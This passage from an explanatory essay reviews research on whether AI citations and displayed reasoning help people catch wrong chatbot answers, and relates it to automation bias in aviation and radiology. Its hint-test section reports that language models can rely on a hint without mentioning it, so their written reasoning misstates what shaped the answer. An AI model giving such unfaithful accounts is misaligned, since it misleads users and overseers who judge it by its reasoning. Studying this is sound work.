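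With the notes, readers trusted the better answer in 165 of 300 comparisons, up from 84. The notes were all truthful and blunt. In some pairs, the better answer came with a list of supporting passages, while the worse one came with a notice that it had "no traceable origin". Ordinary chatbots seldom attach such a notice to answers from memory. The study therefore shows that people can use accurate information about sources, but not that they can recognize decorative citations.

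Even with this help, people failed to pick the better answer in 135 of the 300 comparisons. Some preferred the worse answer because it was clearer or more practical, and some thought sources were irrelevant to questions of opinion, such as which Marvel film is best. Six of the workers made 180 of the 300 comparisons, so the totals largely reflect the habits of a few people.

A pilot study in Seoul came closer to measuring reliance. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park gave six people obscure quiz questions along with a chatbot's answers, half of which were wrong. They could press a button to open the cited source, which either supported the answer or was unrelated to it. They then decided whether to adopt the answer as their own.

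| | Matching source | Unrelated source |
|---|---|---|
| Answers adopted when the chatbot expressed no doubt | 63% | 60% |
| Answers adopted after opening the source | 58% | 16% |

When the chatbot sounded sure, the source's content made almost no difference overall to whether people adopted the answer, but it made a large difference when they opened the source. The pilot had six participants, so this is only a hint, and the numbers behind it are strange. The published averages imply that people adopted about 99% of the answers whose unrelated sources they left unopened, but only 62% of those whose matching sources they left unopened, even though the two sets should have looked alike to people who hadn't opened the sources. Sohn and colleagues also combine right and wrong answers in their adoption figures, so the pilot can't show whether opening the source helped people avoid errors.

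### How often people check

If people respond to sources only after opening them, how often they open them matters. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) recorded 12 students as they judged the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The Reuters Institute asked people in six countries about their own habits for its *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025).

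| Setting | What counted as checking | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues' website | Hovering over a citation | 10% of answers with citations |
| The Seoul pilot | Opening the source | 30% of plain answers, 70% of answers that began "I'm not sure" |
| Students using ChatGPT | Hovering over or clicking a reference | About 22% for hovering, 12% for clicking |
| Google searches with an AI summary | Clicking a source cited in the summary | About 1% of visits |
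| The six-country survey | Saying that one clicks "always or often" | 33% of people who had seen AI search answers |

ChatGPT had the highest rates of the nine chatbots in the student study, even though the students' task was to judge accuracy. The students still gave most of the chatbots satisfaction scores above 4 out of 5. In the Seoul pilot, participants mainly had to decide whether to accept an answer, and they could not search elsewhere. Both settings probably encouraged more checking than everyday use does.

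The 1% figure may be somewhat low, because Chapekis and colleagues counted clicks on only the first three sources and collected the summaries in April, by which time Google may have changed some of them. But even a rate several times higher would leave the great majority of citations unopened. The survey counts people and the 1% figure counts visits, but a third of users could hardly click "often" if only one visit in a hundred led to a click. People probably overestimate how much they check, as the Reuters Institute itself warns they might.

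Click rates are a poor measure of how sceptical readers are, because a click doesn't always signal doubt. On Ding and colleagues' website, people who checked citations trusted the answers less. But in the six-country survey, 46% of people who trusted AI search answers said they clicked through, compared with 20% of those who distrusted them, according to PPC Land's *Public trust in AI generated news remains low despite rising usage*. People who find an answer convincing may want to read more, while those who find it dubious may ignore the whole summary. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* describes another Reuters Institute survey, covering 27 markets, in which 44% of chatbot users who clicked through from news answers said they did so to verify facts.

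### Small effects on ratings, unknown effects on decisions

The two main experiments used different scales, so we compare their effects in standard deviations, which measure how much ratings typically vary. Citations raised trust by about 0.17 standard deviations on Ding and colleagues' website and by about 0.08 in Li and Aral's larger experiment. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a cited answer would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an uncited one about 55% of the time in the first experiment and 52% in the second, where 50% would mean no effect.

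A newer experiment with 5,151 people also found small effects. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed people a chatbot's answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine, with or without a sign of its sources or confidence. These signs slightly changed people's first impressions of the chatbot, but the effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was right. Outside an experiment, people usually don't find that out right away.

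People were sceptical of the medical answers regardless of what accompanied them. Citations may matter less when the stakes are high, but the participants were rating answers for a study. Someone worried about a real symptom may be more willing to accept a reassuring answer with links.

It is also unclear whether such small changes in ratings affect what people do. A rise of a tenth of a point could leave nearly every decision unchanged, as in the biopsy example, or it could change a small share of decisions across a very large number of searches.

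Neither of the main experiments separated trust in right answers from trust in wrong ones, so we can't calculate d-prime or say how many more errors people accepted because of citations. The experiments also didn't compare citations the model had used with equally relevant ones it hadn't. Participants didn't risk losing money, health or a court case by believing a bad answer. Warren and colleagues mention an earlier experiment that came closer to measuring reliance. Sources made people in that experiment more confident in their own answers, and those who verified the sources were better at judging when to rely on the AI, though they still accepted some of its mistakes.

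## Written reasoning shown beside the answer

Readers can check a citation by opening the page, but when a chatbot shows its reasoning, they have only the text itself to judge. That text may have had little influence on the answer.

### Traces, summaries and justifications

Written reasoning comes in three forms that can look much alike on the screen:

- Reasoning trace: text that a model writes before its answer, often at length.
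- Reasoning summary: a shorter version of the trace, sometimes by a different model.
- Justification: an argument for the answer that a model writes afterwards.

A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on the text before it. A trace is part of the input for the answer, so it can change the answer, although any particular step may have no effect. A summary can't change the answer, but it may accurately describe a trace that did. A justification comes after the answer, so it can't change it either, though it may happen to name a reason that affected it.

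*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seem to be summaries instead of the reasoning traces themselves. A summary could misrepresent a trace even if that trace shaped the answer.

### Changing a step

Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24. It writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, then adds them to get 408. An experimenter changes 68 to 71, cuts the text off there and asks for the answer. If the model now gives 411, it used the step. If it still gives 408, it may have ignored the step or corrected the mistake.

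Zhao and colleagues use this kind of test to score reasoning steps. Suppose changing a step lowers the model's confidence in its original answer from 90% to 40% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 50% to 30% when they are altered too. The step's score is the average of the two drops, ½ × (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.35, which is far above the 0.005 cut-off for a decorative step.

Even large models write many steps that fall below that cut-off. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps from Qwen3.6-35B counted as decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Larger models generally wrote fewer decorative steps. Most of the low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations. Low-scoring steps were mixed in with steps that affected the answer, so a reader couldn't tell them apart by position.

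Some passages in which a model checks its own work were also decorative. In one example, the experimenters altered the numbers in the earlier steps but left a correct check in place. The model ignored the check and gave a wrong answer. This matters for trust because a line like "let me verify this" might reassure a reader.

### Where the steps do the work

Models do rely on their written steps to solve some math problems. When Zhao and colleagues removed the highest-scoring steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's solutions to MATH problems and had the model answer again, its accuracy fell quickly. When they removed the lowest-scoring steps first, the model kept most of its accuracy with up to half of the steps gone.

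The second result also partly answers the objection that a step might look decorative only because another step repeats it, like the two web pages that both gave Berlin as the capital. Removing half of the steps at once should often have removed both copies, yet accuracy stayed mostly intact.

Zhao and colleagues also trained a smaller Nemotron model on 300 solutions with the lowest-scoring half of the steps removed. The average length of its solutions to MATH problems fell from 732 to 488 tokens (short pieces of text), while its accuracy stayed at 88%. They call this a 66% reduction in the abstract, but it is a reduction of one third.

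Scores on commonsense questions followed a similar pattern, with many near zero and a few high. A step probably matters most when later steps depend on its result and the model can't easily get that result without writing it down, as in a long calculation. A model needs little written reasoning for a fact it can recall directly, such as the capital of Germany.

The wording of a step doesn't determine whether the model uses it. Zhao and colleagues compared the model's internal values at high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added the difference to its values at a step it had been ignoring. This could make the model use the step, even if that meant adopting an error they had planted there. Subtracting the difference could make the model ignore a step it had been following.

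### Adding a hint

Hint tests look for influences that the reasoning leaves out. They work like this:

1. The experimenter asks the model a multiple-choice question.
2. The experimenter asks again, adding a hint such as a remark that a professor favours answer C.
3. If the model switches to C, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the remark.

disclosure rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the hint / all answers that switched to the hint

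In an invented example, a model switches to the hinted answer on 50 of 200 questions and mentions the hint in 15 of those cases, a disclosure rate of 30%. Models don't always give the same answer twice, so a few of the switches might have happened without the hint. If five did, and the model didn't mention the hint in any of them, the corrected rate would be 15/45, or 33%.

Zhao and colleagues cite papers including *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) as evidence that models can rely on a hint without acknowledging it.

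A trace can fail a hint test without being decorative. The hint may lead the model to write an argument for C, and that argument may then determine the answer. Such a trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint's influence, like the bank's explanation that gave the applicant's income but left out the postcode. A trace could also mention the hint and still consist mostly of steps that had no effect on the answer. So a hint test can expose an omission, but a step test is needed to show whether the displayed steps mattered.

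### Which texts help people spot wrong answers?

Palod and colleagues tested how each form of written reasoning affects people. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and showed each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, had answered four of the eight correctly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Most couldn't solve the problems alone, so they had a reason to read the text.

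Of the five groups of 25 people, one saw only the answers. The other four also saw either R1's trace, a summary of it, a justification, or arguments both for and against the answer. The d-primes in the table are converted from the group averages.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements | d-prime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 0.16 |
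| Trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 0.57 |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 0.39 |
| Justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 0.54 |

The paper's results don't support its abstract, which concludes that traces and justifications "increase user acceptance of LLM predictions regardless of their correctness", and that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw traces accepted more right answers but no more wrong ones, and they distinguished right from wrong answers about as well as people who saw the two-sided arguments. Only the justification raised acceptance of wrong answers, and only by 3.8 percentage points.

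That rise could easily be due to chance. Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points. The two-sided arguments lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 points, about one standard error. Acceptance of right answers rose by 14.6 points with traces, a little over two standard errors, but that overstates the evidence because each person made several judgements.

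Palod and colleagues also calculated what they call false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was 47.3% for people who saw only the answers and lower for every group that also saw some form of text, ranging from 40.9% to 43.9%.

After each problem, people also said whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said yes for 83% of the justifications but only 56.5% of the traces, even though the justifications had played no part in reaching the answers. A different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the justifications after R1 had already answered.

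Readability may explain some of this. The justifications were at most 250 words, while one of the traces returns to earlier points, repeats a formula check and ends with notes on how to format the answer.

People who found a trace helpful accepted the answer 86.7% of the time, and 55.8% of their judgements were correct. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted the answer only 35.6% of the time, and 66.7% of their judgements were correct. These groups weren't random, since a confusing trace may be a sign that the question was hard for the model. If so, the confusing parts of a raw trace could be useful information that a tidy summary removes.

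Two-sided arguments can help for a similar reason. DeepSeek V3 had instructions to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong, so a justification was no evidence that the answer was correct. With arguments on both sides, readers could compare their strength. When an answer is wrong, the critic has a real mistake to find. For one correct answer to a calculus problem, the argument against it was only that someone might have calculated part of the integral as −1 instead of 1. A careful reader might notice that this doesn't identify a mistake in the answer.

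Palod and colleagues review earlier experiments with less encouraging results. In one, by Sharma and colleagues, people who saw one response at a time rated responses equally trustworthy whether their explanations were genuine or unfaithful. In another, by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, explanations from a language model made people rely more on both right and wrong answers to general-knowledge questions.

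### When people know something the AI doesn't

Reasoning might be especially persuasive when it leaves out something the reader knows. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people play hiring managers. Participants saw ratings of job candidates and ten past hiring decisions, and predicted whether each new candidate should get the job. They decided first alone and then again after seeing a recommendation from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and earned money for each correct decision.

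For the first 20 candidates, people and the AI both had ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, people also saw a rating for personality fit, which stood for what a manager might learn in an interview. The experimenters told them the AI didn't have this rating.

Personality fit mattered most. The formula that determined the correct decisions gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5. Take two invented candidates, rated from 1 to 5:

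| | Education | Experience | Personality fit | Score without personality | Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A | 4 | 4 | 1 | 8.8 | 10.3 |
| Candidate B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 5.4 | 12.9 |

An AI given only education and experience would rank A higher, but B is the better choice. A manager who has seen the personality ratings should sometimes overrule the AI, however good its reasoning about education and experience is.

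One group saw no reasoning, one saw a brief version and one saw a longer version with three lines of argument. The table gives the results.

| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, people also knew personality fit | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing personality fit, in points | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

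People sensibly agreed with the AI less often once they had information the AI lacked, but those who saw reasoning adjusted less. In the second half, agreement was 4.4 percentage points higher with the long version than with no reasoning, or about one extra agreement in every 23 decisions. Chen and colleagues argue that the reasoning led people to give less weight to what they knew. The reasoning was a coherent argument based on education and experience, and readers had only a single number to weigh against it. The brief version had much the same effect as the long one, so the length of the reasoning seems to have mattered less than whether people saw any.

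In the first half, the AI was more accurate than people working alone, so agreeing with it more often wasn't a mistake. Reasoning seems to have made people slightly more accurate in that half, which left less room for improvement when they learned about personality fit. Part of the smaller gain could therefore come from a better start rather than worse decisions later. The rise in agreement in the second half is stronger evidence that people gave their extra knowledge too little weight.

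The experiment doesn't show whether people would have responded the same way to decorative reasoning. Chen and colleagues used reworked versions of Gemini's original reasoning and didn't test which steps had affected its recommendations. No group saw irrelevant or nonsensical reasoning.

### Rationales for rejecting proposals

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examined a harder kind of decision, with no formula for the right answer. In an experiment with MIT Solve, which runs funding challenges for projects with social benefits, 72 experts and 156 other screeners evaluated 48 entries to a 2024 health challenge. They worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or with the same recommendation and a written rationale.

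Screeners who saw AI recommendations, with or without rationales, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. Rationales made no significant difference when the criteria were factual. When the criteria called for personal judgement, screeners, including experts, followed the recommendation 12 percentage points more often if it came with a rationale. Lane and colleagues describe the rationales as plausible narratives rather than accounts of how GPT-4 reached its recommendations.

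A 2026 abstract of the paper, published by the innovation research group TECHNIS for a seminar, compares the decisions with those of an independent expert panel. Recommendations improved decision quality only when they came without rationales. Evaluators were especially likely to follow advice to reject an entry when they saw a rationale, which "substantially" increased false negatives. Wright (2026) explains in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that these were entries the evaluators rejected but the panel thought should advance.

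The abstract doesn't give the size of the increase. An earlier version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), was more cautious, reporting only that rationales "may" have increased the rejection of promising but unconventional entries. It also found that both groups with AI did better than screeners without it. In both versions, rationales made people follow the AI more but gave no better results than the recommendation alone. False negatives here are based on the expert panel's judgement, not on whether entries went on to succeed.

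According to the 2026 abstract, rationales suppressed useful disagreement because people read the persuasive text instead of checking the entry. Mouse-tracking data in the 2025 paper suggest that this doesn't happen to everyone. When GPT-4 recommended failing an entry on factual grounds, screeners who clicked more on the recommendation overruled it more often, especially when it included a rationale. They may have found weaknesses in the argument, or they may have clicked more because they already had doubts.

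### Confidence without accuracy

An explanation can also make people surer of a decision without making the decision better. Lukassen and colleagues tested for this effect using forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the explanations and stood in for human readers, so the results may not apply to people.

In one of Lukassen and colleagues' five experiments, the models guessed how far off each forecast would be. They were right 41.7% of the time when given figures about the forecasting model and its inputs, and 39.2% when also given a written explanation of those figures. Their confidence rose from 3.33 out of 5 to 3.81 with the figures, and to 3.92 with the explanation added. Adding the explanation did not significantly change accuracy or confidence.

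Lukassen and colleagues report that explanations raised confidence but did not improve accuracy in any of five experiments, which totalled 2,730 judgements. Explanations also seemed to make the models worse at flagging unreliable forecasts when the experimenters corrupted the input data.

A study of physicians had more encouraging results. According to the trade publication DHInsights, diagnostic accuracy improved by 17.7% when physicians saw an AI's prediction with a written explanation and by 25.8% when they saw the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. Physicians who read explanations did have a better sense of when they were right. That could help even without a gain in accuracy, because a doctor who doubts a diagnosis can order another test before acting on it.

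## Why people accept evidence they do not check

Most readers don't open an AI's citations. People treated automated equipment in much the same way long before chatbots existed. Psychologists who study aviation called this habit automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself.

### Errors of omission and commission

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports one of the founding experiments on automation bias. Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation*, describes the procedure in detail. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered a red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. These students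 knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

Over 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. This allowed Skitka to count two kinds of error:

- Omission error: missing a problem because the aid didn't announce it. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events on average, or 41%. Students without an aid missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%.
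- Commission error: following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it. Students followed 3.92 of the six wrong instructions on average, or 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and 23% followed all six.

On average, the students underestimated the aid, guessing that it gave correct instructions 82% of the time when it did so 94% of the time. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but they were asked about this after the flights and may have been excusing their mistakes.

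Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. Someone who always obeyed the aid and ignored the gauges would have got 88 right. Relying on the aid too much was therefore better than having no aid, although checking the gauges as well would have been better still.

### Attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, connected these errors to research on complacency, which is the failure to monitor a machine closely enough. Complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the automated one competes with the others for attention. Parasuraman and Manzey argued that automation bias depends partly on the same limits of attention. They found complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices, so ignorance of the subject is unlikely to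 be the whole cause.

People can follow an aid's wrong instruction without looking at the gauge. They can also read the gauge but trust the aid instead, or look at the gauge without taking in what it shows. A reader who opens a cited page can still make the last two mistakes, for example by skimming past the sentence that contradicts the answer.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience in *Automation bias in action*. The readers examined mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with an AI that marked suspicious areas. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (July 2026), the readers working alone detected 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but only 39% when they used the AI.

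The readers' eyes moved in nearly the same way both times. On these cases, fixations fell from 0.47 to 0.44 per second, and the average fixation shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. That change seems too small to explain why readers missed nearly half of the cancers they had caught before, unless it was concentrated on the tumours themselves. They may have looked at the right place and taken the absence of a mark as reassurance.

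False marks did not mislead these readers, who correctly cleared healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked 39% of the time with AI and 21% without it. Everyone did the two rounds in the same order, so practice or a change in caution could have contributed to both results. An earlier eye-tracking study, described by RSNA (2025), found that AI improved cancer detection and helped radiologists focus more on suspicious areas. Marks that draw the eye to the right places could also make people less careful about the rest of the image.

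### Expertise

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
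|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled cases right. Diagnostic Imaging points out that the experiment did not include readings without AI, so the gap between the columns reflects both the benefit of good suggestions and the harm from bad ones. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the system was simulated.

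*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine radiologists found aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers rated it as certainly harmless 7 times in 30, compared with 19 times in 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers did so 19 times in 30 both with and without it. There were only three readers at each experience level. The inexperienced readers also benefited most from the AI, detecting every aneurysm with its help and 69% without it.

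*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found that wrong AI feedback lowered radiography students' accuracy by 9.6% and qualified radiographers' by 4.3%.

A chatbot's advice comes as fluent text instead of a category or a mark. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) tested such advice on 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the experimenters had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

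Physicians given error-free AI recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given recommendations with errors in three cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all of the harm fell on those three cases, the loss on each would average about 28 points. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the bad advice may have been larger. The trial shows that bad advice led to worse reasoning than good advice, even among trained physicians, but it had no group without AI, so it does not show that they would have done better with no advice.

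### Four explanations

These experiments show that people often accept bad advice from a machine, but not why displayed evidence would make them more likely to accept it. There are at least four possible explanations, and each makes a falsifiable prediction.

| Explanation | What it assumes | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| The form of a reason is a cue | Sound claims usually come with reasons or sources, so people respond to their presence without processing the content | Nonsense should work about as well as a real reason if it has the same form |
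| People weigh the cost of checking | Checking takes effort, and people make that effort only when they expect it to be worthwhile | Cheaper checks and higher rewards should reduce over-reliance |
| An invitation to check suggests honesty | Someone with something to hide would avoid inspection | A link that readers can open should raise trust more than the same source named without a link, even among people who never open it |
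| A good-looking explanation improves the image of the whole system | People judge what they can't see by what they can | Polish should raise ratings of unrelated qualities, such as fairness |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The effort of checking can explain why someone leaves a link unopened, but not why the unopened link makes the answer more believable.

### Changing the cost of a check

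*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) directly tested whether people accept AI answers unchecked because checking takes effort. People solved mazes with help from a simulated AI, whose answers sometimes came with an explanation. The experimenters varied the difficulty of the mazes, the clarity of the explanations and the reward for a correct answer.

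Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that over-reliance on AI is at least partly "a strategic choice". When people solved harder mazes with an AI's help, those who saw explanations accepted fewer wrong answers than those who saw only the AI's prediction. The explanations saved effort because checking a suggested route is fairly quick, while solving a hard maze takes a long time. When explanations were harder to understand, people used them less and over-relied on the AI more. A bonus for correct answers reduced over-reliance. People were also willing to give up some money for an AI with clearer explanations.

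Adding an explanation helped people reject wrong answers, which should not have happened if explanations worked only as cues. The effect of the bonus is less decisive evidence against that view, because a cue might also stop working when more money is at stake. In the copying-machine experiment, people seemed to attend to the reason only when the favour was large.

Other evidence also fits the idea that people check when the likely benefit justifies the effort. In the Seoul pilot, people opened sources more often when the chatbot's answers were hedged, which would have made an error seem more likely and a check more worthwhile. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Expertise could reduce over-reliance by making checks easier. A specialist can, for example, recognise a harmless loop in a blood vessel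 at a glance. But experts may also know which features of an explanation to ignore, so we can't tell from their greater resistance which account of over-reliance is right.

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred to AI more when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. The effect was particularly strong when they saw a language model's explanation first. People who already have an answer can easily notice when the AI's differs, while those without one have to start the check from scratch.

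People may also accept an AI's advice without believing it, because rejecting it can be risky. Two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment said they would feel compelled to follow up a finding the AI had marked, even if they doubted it, because of the possible legal consequences.

### When not checking is reasonable

When errors are rare and checks are slow, leaving a link unopened can be sensible. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can misdescribe why people make mistakes with computer support and lead to ineffective remedies. For instance, retraining people to be less trusting won't help much if they were already using limited time well.

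Suppose a check takes two minutes and catching an error avoids all the time it would have cost. The check pays if:

chance of catching an error × minutes the error would cost > 2

Opening a source doesn't catch every wrong answer, because some sources repeat the same mistake. In the earlier invented example, 20% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, and the sources failed to support 70% of those. Opening a source therefore catches an error 0.20 × 0.70 = 14% of the time, and is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 2 / 0.14, or about 14 minutes. The table shows what happens when the chatbot gets better but its wrong answers are just as easy to catch.

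| Answers that are wrong | Chance of catching an error | An error must cost more than |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14% | 14 minutes |
| 5% | 3.5% | 57 minutes |
| 1% | 0.7% | 4 hours 46 minutes |

False alarms raise the threshold. In the same example, the sources also failed to support 10% of the right answers, which is 8% of all answers. If each of these leads to ten minutes of unnecessary searching, the average check takes 2.8 minutes instead of 2, and the threshold in the first row rises from 14 minutes to 20.

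By this calculation, few people should open the sources for a film's release date, but someone about to change the dose of a medicine should open the sources for that advice even if the chatbot is right 99% of the time. A more accurate system can also make it reasonable to check less, so the remaining errors are more likely to go unnoticed.

The defence depends on people knowing roughly how often the system is wrong, which they seldom do for a new kind of question. It also depends on them suffering the consequences of a mistake themselves, but a missed cancer harms the patient far more than a few seconds' extra attention would inconvenience the radiologist. Even when people have a good reason not to check, that doesn't justify believing the answer more.

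### Irrelevant photographs and brain images

*Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (Newman, Garry and colleagues, 2012) found that people more often judged a claim true when a related photograph appeared beside it, even though the photograph was no evidence for the claim. For example, a picture of macadamia nuts made people more likely to believe that the nuts belong to the same evolutionary family as peaches.

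Later experiments complicate the earlier evidence that people treat a picture's presence as a cue to truth. In *Truthiness and falsiness of trivia claims depend on judgmental contexts* (2015), Newman and colleagues found that unrelated photographs did not raise belief and sometimes lowered it. People therefore processed the picture at least enough to notice whether it matched the subject. Chu and colleagues likewise did not detect that random blobs made people more likely to follow an AI's guesses about age. A decorative citation to a page on the right topic may be more persuasive than one that is obviously out of place.

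The photographs also had no detectable effect when each person saw either only claims with photographs or only claims without them, so the effect seems to depend on contrast between neighbouring claims. Citations probably don't work in quite the same way. If they did, they should stop raising trust once every answer has them, but trust still rose slightly in both main citation experiments, which assigned people to see citations or not.

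Studies of brain images now offer little support for the idea that an impressive picture makes the material around it seem better. *Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) reported that readers rated the scientific reasoning in short articles more highly when the articles included a brain image. But *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (Michael, Newman and colleagues, 2013) reported ten replications with nearly 2,000 people, in which the image had little or no effect.

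Irrelevant text about the brain can make bad explanations of human behaviour more satisfying. *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (Weisberg, Keil and colleagues, 2008) found this effect in novices and in students taking a neuroscience course, but not in experts. *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues, 2015) also found that such text made explanations more appealing, and that adding brain images did not increase the effect. Irrelevant information from prestigious sciences such as physics was less persuasive than neuroscience. This suggests that the extra material had to seem like the right kind of reason for the claim, not just sound scientific.

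Results with AI explanations are also mixed. The bar exam experiment partly supports the idea, because accuracy statistics improved the model's rating for racial fairness but did not clearly improve its other fairness ratings.

People may also think well of an AI before it explains anything. Aalto University's *Just believing that an AI is helping boosts your performance* describes an experiment in which participants did a letter-recognition task faster and more attentively when they falsely believed an AI was helping them, even if the experimenters had told them it would make them worse. To measure what an explanation adds, experimenters therefore have to compare the same supposed AI with and without the explanation.

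### Does an invitation to check suggest honesty?

In *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier (1986) described trust as letting others take care of something one cares about, with some discretion over how they do it. Someone who supervises every step hasn't granted that discretion. If Baier is right, leaving a link unopened can be part of trusting a source.

Baier was explaining what trust is, not how links affect readers. The honesty explanation also assumes that people take an offer of inspection as a sign that there is nothing to find. Between people, that inference is often sensible. A seller who invites a buyer to have a used car inspected is probably not hiding a cracked engine, because the buyer might accept and find it.

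The citation experiments are compatible with the idea that people trust a claim more when they have the chance to check it, but they don't test that idea. Random and broken links seemed checkable to anyone who didn't try them, but they also looked like ordinary citations, and that appearance alone could explain the results. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing some people a link and others the same source as plain text that they had no means of looking up. If only the link raised trust, the chance to check would be the cause.

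Even if readers do reason this way, they have less reason to trust an AI's links than the car seller's offer. The offer is informative because making it would be risky for a dishonest seller. A chatbot can attach a link to every answer with almost no effort, and its developer seldom faces consequences when a source fails to support a claim. In *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, the court sanctioned the lawyer who had filed cases invented by ChatGPT.

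## When displayed evidence helps people catch errors

A chatbot can attach a link with almost no effort, but opening the link can still show a reader that the answer is wrong. Displayed evidence should improve people's judgement if checking it takes less effort than working out the answer, and if it visibly fails to support the answer when the answer is wrong.

### What makes evidence checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) offers a theory of why experiments on AI advice kept giving conflicting results. Fok and Weld argue that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. Other researchers had wanted explanations to be easy to understand or to spell out the AI's reasoning, but an explanation could do both and still not help, because someone can follow an argument without being able to tell whether its conclusion is true.

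Microsoft's *Verification-focused explanations* illustrates the idea with a maze, a kind of puzzle where Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations could reduce over-reliance. The AI says there is a route from the start to the exit and draws it. A wrong route has to cross a wall, which anyone following the line can see. But if the AI says the maze has no route, it can't prove that by drawing a line, so even within one task, some answers may be much easier to check than others.

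Fok and Weld think that people can't easily verify an AI's answer in most tasks, whatever explanation comes with it. Nobody can look at a student's record and see whether the student will drop out. A box on an X-ray shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to interpret the shadow inside it. Answers to factual questions can be easier to verify because a page may state them directly.

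Even checkable evidence helps only if people check it. Roughly:

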